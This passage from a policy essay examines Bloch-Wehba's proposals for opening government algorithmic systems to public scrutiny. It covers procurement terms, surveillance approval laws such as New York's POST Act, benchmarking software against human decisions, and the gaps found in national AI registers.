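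Other critics doubt that disclosure achieves much. In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limitations of transparency and question whether seeing a system enables people to understand or govern it. Citizens who discover a fault may be unable to punish the officials responsible. Meehan (2023), in *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability*, observes that disclosures often go unread and that large firms can more easily afford to produce them than smaller competitors can. She would fund an agency to commission independent audits and impose financial penalties on companies and their leaders.

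Pamuk worries about who interprets the disclosed material. Experts often explain a complex model by building a simpler one that imitates it, and they must choose which of its features to keep. Few citizens or officials can check those choices. Governments often hire the experts from the companies that develop the tools, so disclosure may leave the public dependent on the industry it was supposed to expose. Pamuk would make officials publicly defend a system's purpose, the measure it optimises, and how it distributes benefits and burdens.

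Bloch-Wehba anticipates much of this. She calls her proposal a "thin" version of transparency and grants that it doesn't meet the same needs as an explanation. She replies that disclosure could create a "market for expertise", since journalists and civil society groups have more reason to learn how to analyse government material if more of it is released. She names The Markup, The Appeal and The Marshall Project as nonprofit outlets that were already doing so. She also argues that disclosure is a precondition of accountability.

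The market for expertise partly addresses Pamuk's concern, because reporters can consult experts who don't work for the vendor. ProPublica's role in exposing New York's DNA software is a good example. But a national outlet is more likely to examine a tool used in thousands of criminal cases than one that a rural county uses to allocate home care. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) state in the subtitle of *Transparent to whom?* that there is "No algorithmic accountability without a critical audience". Disclosure gives such an audience material to examine but doesn't fund the work.

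"Precondition" is a little too strong, because courts can sometimes hold an agency to account for secrecy itself. The West Virginia court barred a care formula that the state had not disclosed, and the Houston teachers' lawsuit got as far as it did because their ratings were secret. But the people in both cases knew that an algorithm had affected them. Someone the police identify using undisclosed facial recognition may never find out, and in that situation Bloch-Wehba's claim is hard to dispute. By early 2020, more than 600 law enforcement agencies had begun using Clearview AI, which matches faces against photographs taken from social media, and the agencies often did not tell the public.

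### Public approval before use

Bloch-Wehba wants the public to have a say before an agency buys or uses a system. She describes several models for this, which differ in how much power they give the public.

Nashville, Seattle and Cambridge, Massachusetts, require legislative approval before they acquire new surveillance technology, as well as published policies and impact assessments. The American Civil Liberties Union has drafted a model bill for other places to adopt. These ordinances come closest to what Bloch-Wehba's argument calls for, because they let elected representatives refuse a purchase.

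Washington State's 2020 law on facial recognition requires an agency to consult the public before it may "develop, procure or use" the technology. The agency must prepare an accountability report and open it to public comment, with at least three community meetings. Bloch-Wehba singles this out as a victory, but commenting on a report is a weaker form of control than voting on a purchase. She also warns that trade secrecy could leave such assessments with little meaningful content, and that vendors might come to influence them.

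New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, also from 2020, is an even weaker form of control. The police department (NYPD) has to publish an "impact and use policy" for each surveillance technology and invite comments, but the law doesn't require a vote of approval. It does provide for annual audits by the NYPD's inspector general, whose office is part of the New York City Department of Investigation.

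The audits have found substantial gaps. According to *New York Police Department flouts technology oversight law, report finds* (2024), the department had omitted details about health and safety effects and about the collection and use of data. It maintained that its robot dog, Digidog, did not need a new policy. Complaints at a city council hearing in February 2025 included vague policies, too little detail on who could see data and how long the police kept it, and single policies that covered several technologies, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Recent reports and ongoing challenges in NYPD's compliance with the POST Act* (2025).

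The New York City Police Department accepted five of the recommendations from the audit that covered Digidog and a robot in Times Square, and rejected two, according to Amsterdam News' *NYPD accepts majority of oversight recommendations* (2025). It accepted a larger share across all subjects, agreeing to 21 of the inspector general's 24 recommendations from 2024. In April 2026 the New York City Department of Investigation reported that the police had responded favourably to more than 75 percent of the 275 recommendations in its annual report. But that figure includes recommendations the police had accepted only "in principle" as well as those they had carried out.

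The auditor's office is also short of staff. Hoodline (2026) calculated that the office would have roughly one investigator for every 2,400 officers even if it filled its vacancies. The inspector general, Jeanene Barrett, left in December 2025, and the city's directory still listed her the following spring.

Albert Fox Cahn, who heads the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, considered the Act essential to gaining even slight insight into the billions of dollars' worth of equipment the NYPD had bought since the attacks of 11 September 2001. He also wanted the council to enforce it more strictly. New Yorkers learned more about police technology in the Act's first years, but the department can still publish a vague policy and keep using the equipment. These limits are weak evidence against laws like Nashville's, which require a council vote, because the NYPD never had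 to win one. Councillors who vote on a technology still need the vendor's test results to judge it.

### Workers and social movements

*Algorithmic Governance from the Bottom Up* (Bloch-Wehba, 2022), published a year after the essay, presents three case studies of technology workers and social movements resisting tools that expand surveillance and direct public money to private firms. Because these tools combine state and corporate power, the movements have had to organise both inside and outside companies. Bloch-Wehba argues that the usual approaches to regulation still privilege firms and elite institutions and push the movements' demands aside. She wants workers and the public to have more influence over how companies and governments work together.

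Workers could provide inside knowledge and resistance that her other proposals don't. An engineer at a vendor may know what a system does even when no records law covers the vendor's files, and can refuse to build it. But engineers are not elected, and mass layoffs in the technology industry have made refusal riskier.

Outside pressure also works better on some companies than on others. In June 2020, during the protests against racist policing, Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to the police, after similar moves by Amazon and IBM. All three had plenty of other customers. Clearview AI, which had announced a month earlier that it would stop supplying private companies, kept selling to the police.

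## Using contracts and publication to open government AI

A government has the most influence over a vendor before signing a contract. An agency that is paying for a system can set terms, though Bloch-Wehba admits in her Knight Institute essay that using the law of outsourcing to bring outsourced software under public control might seem ironic. She wants agencies to favour open vendors when awarding contracts, and to make vendors share information in return for public money. She also wants governments to test the systems they use and consult the public about them.

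### Choosing vendors and limiting secrecy

Suppose one company offers a county a fraud-scoring tool for $900,000 and insists on secrecy, while another asks for $1 million and will let the county publish its test results. If the county takes the lowest bid, the secretive company wins. Bloch-Wehba develops a suggestion by the AI Now Institute, a research group, into a rule that would require the county to consider whether each bidder relies on trade secrecy to shield its algorithm from the public, along with any attempt to evade public records laws. Many states would have to change their procurement laws to adopt this rule.

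The county could consider the secrecy and still choose the cheaper bid. Reserving a fixed share of the points used to score bids for openness would make the secrecy harder to ignore, but Bloch-Wehba doesn't propose this.

She also proposes that governments encourage vendors to follow open standards, which are published technical rules that companies, officials and outside groups develop together. Her model is a 2016 federal policy on source code that discouraged agencies from buying custom software when an existing product would do and told them to consider open standards. She acknowledged in 2021 that standards for AI were at an early stage and that the technology might be too new for them.

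At a minimum, Bloch-Wehba wants statutes to limit agencies' power to sign contracts that purport to override records laws. Agencies have sometimes refused to release audits and test results of policing software, saying that release would violate nondisclosure agreements. A statute could rule out that argument, but the vendor could still invoke Exemption 4 unless it had consented to publication in the contract.

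Bloch-Wehba's two legislative models concern criminal cases. Idaho's 2019 law requires pretrial risk tools, such as the one the Arnold Foundation offered to courts, to be "transparent". It forbids the tools' builders and users to invoke trade secrecy against a party to a criminal case who asks for the evidence. It also opens the records used to build and validate a tool to public inspection, which comes close to what she wants for all government software. The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, which Representative Mark Takano introduced in Congress in September 2019, would stop anyone from using the trade secret privilege alone to withhold evidence from a defendant. Congress did not pass it or the versions he introduced in 2021 and 2024. Bloch-Wehba thinks both measures are too narrow because neither covers facial recognition, predictive policing or licence plate readers.

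Citizens also have less power to enforce a contract than a records law. Bloch-Wehba cites the law professor Jody Freeman's observation that courts enforce government contracts at the request of the supervising agency, not of citizens. An official who doesn't want a bad test result published has little reason to sue the vendor for withholding it. Legislators could address this by letting members of the public enforce the openness terms.

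Federal purchasing rules have changed since the essay, mainly to the benefit of the agencies that buy. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, told them in memorandum M-25-22 to make it easier to change AI suppliers and to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. Memorandum M-26-04, from December 2025, carries out a presidential order against ideological bias in large language models. Under it, agencies must obtain documents such as a model card, in which a developer summarises how it built and tested a model, and had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. These documents go to the purchasing agency, and neither memorandum adopts Bloch-Wehba's idea that a bidder's reliance on trade secrecy should count against it.

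Some cities have begun to coordinate what they ask AI vendors to disclose. San José leads the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies formed in 2023. The coalition publishes a standard fact sheet for vendors to complete about a system's training data, performance and limitations. A small city can use it instead of writing its own questions, and a vendor that refuses to complete it may be asked for the same form elsewhere. However, each city decides whether to require vendors to complete it.

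### Information in return for public money

Bloch-Wehba takes her second proposal from science policy. In 2013 the White House directed federal agencies to plan for sharing data from publicly funded research. She would apply the same principle to automated decision-making by requiring anyone who receives a public grant or contract for it to share critical information about how their technology works, without waiting for a request. Researchers could then check the products of an industry that some critics accuse of selling "snake oil".

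Such a condition would cover records that FOIA misses, including grant-funded data like those in *Forsham*. A journalist asking about software on a vendor's servers would no longer have to show that the agency controlled the software.

The hard part is deciding which information is critical. Bloch-Wehba acknowledges concerns about security and privacy but leaves the precise limits on disclosure open. Data from benefit claims may include people's medical and financial details, so publishing them could hurt the people the policy is meant to help. A vendor could more safely publish a description of the data, the system's error rates for different groups, and its known faults.

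### Comparing software with human decisions

Governments can learn a lot about a system without seeing inside it. David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho have proposed "prospective benchmarking", in which an agency has people decide a random sample of the cases its software has already decided. Bloch-Wehba suggests publishing the results and inviting public comment on them.

An agency might use software to decide 100,000 benefit claims a year. It could pick 1,000 of them at random and have its officers decide those without seeing the software's answers.

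| | Officer approves | Officer denies |
|---|---|---|
| Software approves | 700 | 20 |
| Software denies | 80 | 200 |

The software and the officers agree on 900 claims, or 90 percent. In 80 of the other 100, the software denied someone whom an officer would have approved. That is 8 percent of the sample, which would mean about 8,000 people over a year. With a random sample, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points at the 95 percent confidence level, so the true figure is probably between 6,300 and 9,700.

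Officers make mistakes too. If a senior panel reviewed the 80 disputed denials and sided with the officer in 60 of them, the estimate would fall to about 6,000 wrongful denials a year. The comparison would also miss any mistake that both the officers and the software made, which is a serious risk if the software learned from officers' past decisions.

The overall figures can hide what happens to a particular group. Suppose 150 people in the sample applied on paper and received 40 of the 80 disputed denials. The rate of disputed denials would be about 27 percent for paper applicants and 5 percent for everyone else.

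Bloch-Wehba worries that an agency convinced its software saves time and money won't look closely for evidence to the contrary, or will not disclose bad results. In this example, the agency could truthfully announce 90 percent agreement and never mention the 80 denials. A duty to publish the whole table would make the denials harder to omit.

Bloch-Wehba also doubts that state and local agencies have the staff or expertise for such tests. At two hours a case, the sample would take one officer about a year. Smaller agencies would find it harder still, because the margin of error depends mainly on sample size. A county with only 2,000 claims a year would have to decide about a third of them again to get the same precision.

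An agency that can afford benchmarking can avoid some of the obstacles that records requesters face. The test requires only the software's answers, so the vendor can't prevent it by withholding code, and Exemption 4 generally wouldn't cover the results.

### AI registers

The public can't comment on a system it has never heard of. In 2017 New York City created a task force to recommend rules for automated decision systems, but the city would not disclose which systems it was using. Bloch-Wehba wanted governments to publish registers of their AI systems, like the ones Helsinki and Amsterdam launched in 2020. She found these much more detailed and easier to use than the surveillance policies that New York's police had begun to publish.

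Many governments now have a register, but few are legally required to keep one. The Global Partnership on AI, an international body, counted 69 active registers and similar collections in 2024. In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) assessed 135 countries on evidence up to September 2025 and found that 58 percent had some kind of framework on AI transparency, but only 18 percent required disclosure of the government's own algorithmic systems.

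The United States is among those that require it. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) tracked individual systems through the federal inventories of 2023, 2024 and 2025. A palimpsest is a manuscript that someone has scraped and written over. The number of entries rose from 710 in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. Because the systems had no permanent identification numbers, the researchers linked entries with matching numbers or titles, used a computer to propose further matches, and checked the most likely ones by hand. They found 1,332 uses of AI that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories.

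In 2024, agencies had classed 272 of these uses as affecting people's rights or safety. OMB then merged the two classes into a single "high-impact" category, defined by the same kinds of effects. Agencies left 44 of the 272 uses, about one in six, out of the new category and no longer had to report impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for them.

Some of the 44 changes may have been justified, but the public often had no way to tell. Agencies moved 28 of the uses directly to "not high-impact" and gave no reason for 18 of those. OMB required agencies to justify deciding that a use they had presumed to be high-impact was not, and the Justice Department gave the same sentence for all 32 of its such entries. One of these was for LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial product whose outputs the department described exactly as it had the year before. The true number of changes could be higher than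 44, since the researchers may have failed to match systems that agencies had renamed.

Information also disappeared from entries. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs listed the patient data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including race or ethnicity, sex and socioeconomic status. In 2025 it left the questions about data blank. Blanks do not always mean refusal, though. The department had also left many questions about risk unanswered. After an April 2026 deadline, it answered them for most of its AI uses and moved the other uses to categories that didn't require an answer.

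The inventory also suggests that vendors have become more important since 2020. Bloch-Wehba cited a study from that year of 157 uses, in which vendors or public-private partnerships supplied nearly half. Among the 2025 entries required to include the developer, 37 percent listed contractors or vendors, and another 26 percent listed a combination of outside and in-house developers. The comparison is rough because the inventory and the study counted systems differently.

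Other countries' registers contain even less about how people can challenge a decision. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, examined records from 72 countries. Of the registers they compared, only the American one included a question about appeals, and only the American and Dutch registers included a question about risks. But American agencies often leave questions unanswered. On average, they filled in 55 percent of the fields the researchers compared. Argentina's register was complete but had only five of these fields.

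Canada published its first federal register of AI systems in November 2025, listing 409 systems. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found that 86 percent were for internal use, and that the entries contained much about technical capabilities but little about staff training or how officials used their own judgment. This omission matters most for software that only advises an official, because readers can't judge its influence without knowing what the official does with the advice.

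Some registers omit the most controversial systems. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, review research showing that Amsterdam and Helsinki listed mostly uncontentious uses and left out sensitive areas such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. The European Union's AI Act creates a public database of high-risk systems but puts those for law enforcement, migration and border control in a non-public section. Bloch-Wehba's case for public control is strongest for systems such as these.

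Bloch-Wehba hoped that the press and watchdog groups such as AlgorithmWatch would use what governments disclosed. In a Dutch study that Peljto and colleagues discuss, watchdogs and oversight authorities said the national register was of limited use to them. More than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and only 5 percent of the entries included an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. But the same study found that filling in the register made civil servants think about whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how to manage its risks. Even an incomplete register can therefore improve decisions inside government. Researchers could discover the faults in the American inventory only because the government had published it.

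### Would openness drive vendors away?

Bloch-Wehba doubts that stricter contracts requiring disclosure would discourage companies from investing in new tools, an objection critics might raise. She notes that many vendors, especially in policing, sell mainly or only to governments. A company that makes gunshot detectors for cities, for example, has few other customers.

This is a good reason to expect such a company to keep bidding, but a weaker reason to expect it to keep investing, because a company that depends on one product has a lot to lose if rivals can copy that product. The risk is much smaller if the government publishes error rates rather than code.

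Her reply is least convincing for the general-purpose AI that governments now buy. According to Das and colleagues' study of the federal inventory, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot in 2025. Microsoft sells Copilot to businesses around the world and could easily do without a county that demanded too much. The federal government has far more bargaining power, but it has not used the inventory to learn much about these products. It asked agencies to report common uses of commercial AI in a separate file, with no questions about the data or human oversight involved in each use.

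Agencies also find it hard to leave a large supplier. In August 2026 Bloch-Wehba told The Geek in Review that an agency whose whole information infrastructure depends on one company faces "serious switching costs", whatever elected officials might want. Such an agency can't credibly threaten to leave, so it needs to secure openness in the first contract.

Still, much of what the public needs to know about a general-purpose assistant belongs to the agency using it, not to the vendor. The agency knows what its staff use the assistant for and what instructions they give it, and it can compare its answers with those of experienced officials. The agency could publish most of this without asking Microsoft to reveal how the model works.

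### Bloch-Wehba's later work

In the essay, Bloch-Wehba focuses on improving the terms on which governments buy technology. Two years later, Bloch-Wehba (2023) discussed public provision as an alternative in *A Public Technology Option*. She told The Geek in Review that European countries do more of this than the United States. She said a government could build technology itself or claim some control over technology it has helped to fund.

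American procurement law favours private suppliers. Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues write in *Provisioning Digital Tools and Systems for Government Use* (2024) that since 1979 Congress has required the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to buy from private suppliers. Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget lets agencies develop their own products only for an "inherently governmental function". Cohen and colleagues, who held a workshop that Bloch-Wehba attended, want the government to rethink the choice between making and buying, and to consult the people concerned while it is designing a system. They note that large agencies are building their own technical teams but smaller ones may be unable to.

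Public provision would remove the vendor's trade secrets, but officials can be secretive too, as New York City was about its DNA software.

Bloch-Wehba has also become more interested in information that does not go straight to the public. In 2021 she contrasted public disclosure with arrangements that leave information with auditors or agencies. *Information Law Pluralism* (Bloch-Wehba 2025) surveys recent technology laws and finds that legislators use many methods besides public disclosure to make companies produce and share information. She argues that information law should address how people produce and validate knowledge as well as who receives it. This addresses a problem that disclosure alone can't solve, because a right to see records is of little use if, as Brauneis and Goodman often found, nobody has recorded whether a program works.

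The hosts of The Geek in Review asked Bloch-Wehba which tool had the most potential, from a list that included audits, impact assessments and independent review. She declined to choose, saying she did not think any one of them would be "the silver bullet for accountability". In her view, the public needs some information about how systems operate in practice, researchers need access to the underlying data, and companies should report directly to their regulators.

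Bloch-Wehba was pessimistic about the prospects for such laws. The president had threatened to sue states that regulated AI too heavily, and the AI company xAI had challenged transparency rules in California and Colorado. She said Colorado had substantially weakened its laws, partly in response. Those disputes are about rules for the whole industry. The contract terms she proposed in 2021 may be easier to defend because the state would be asking for test results as a customer.
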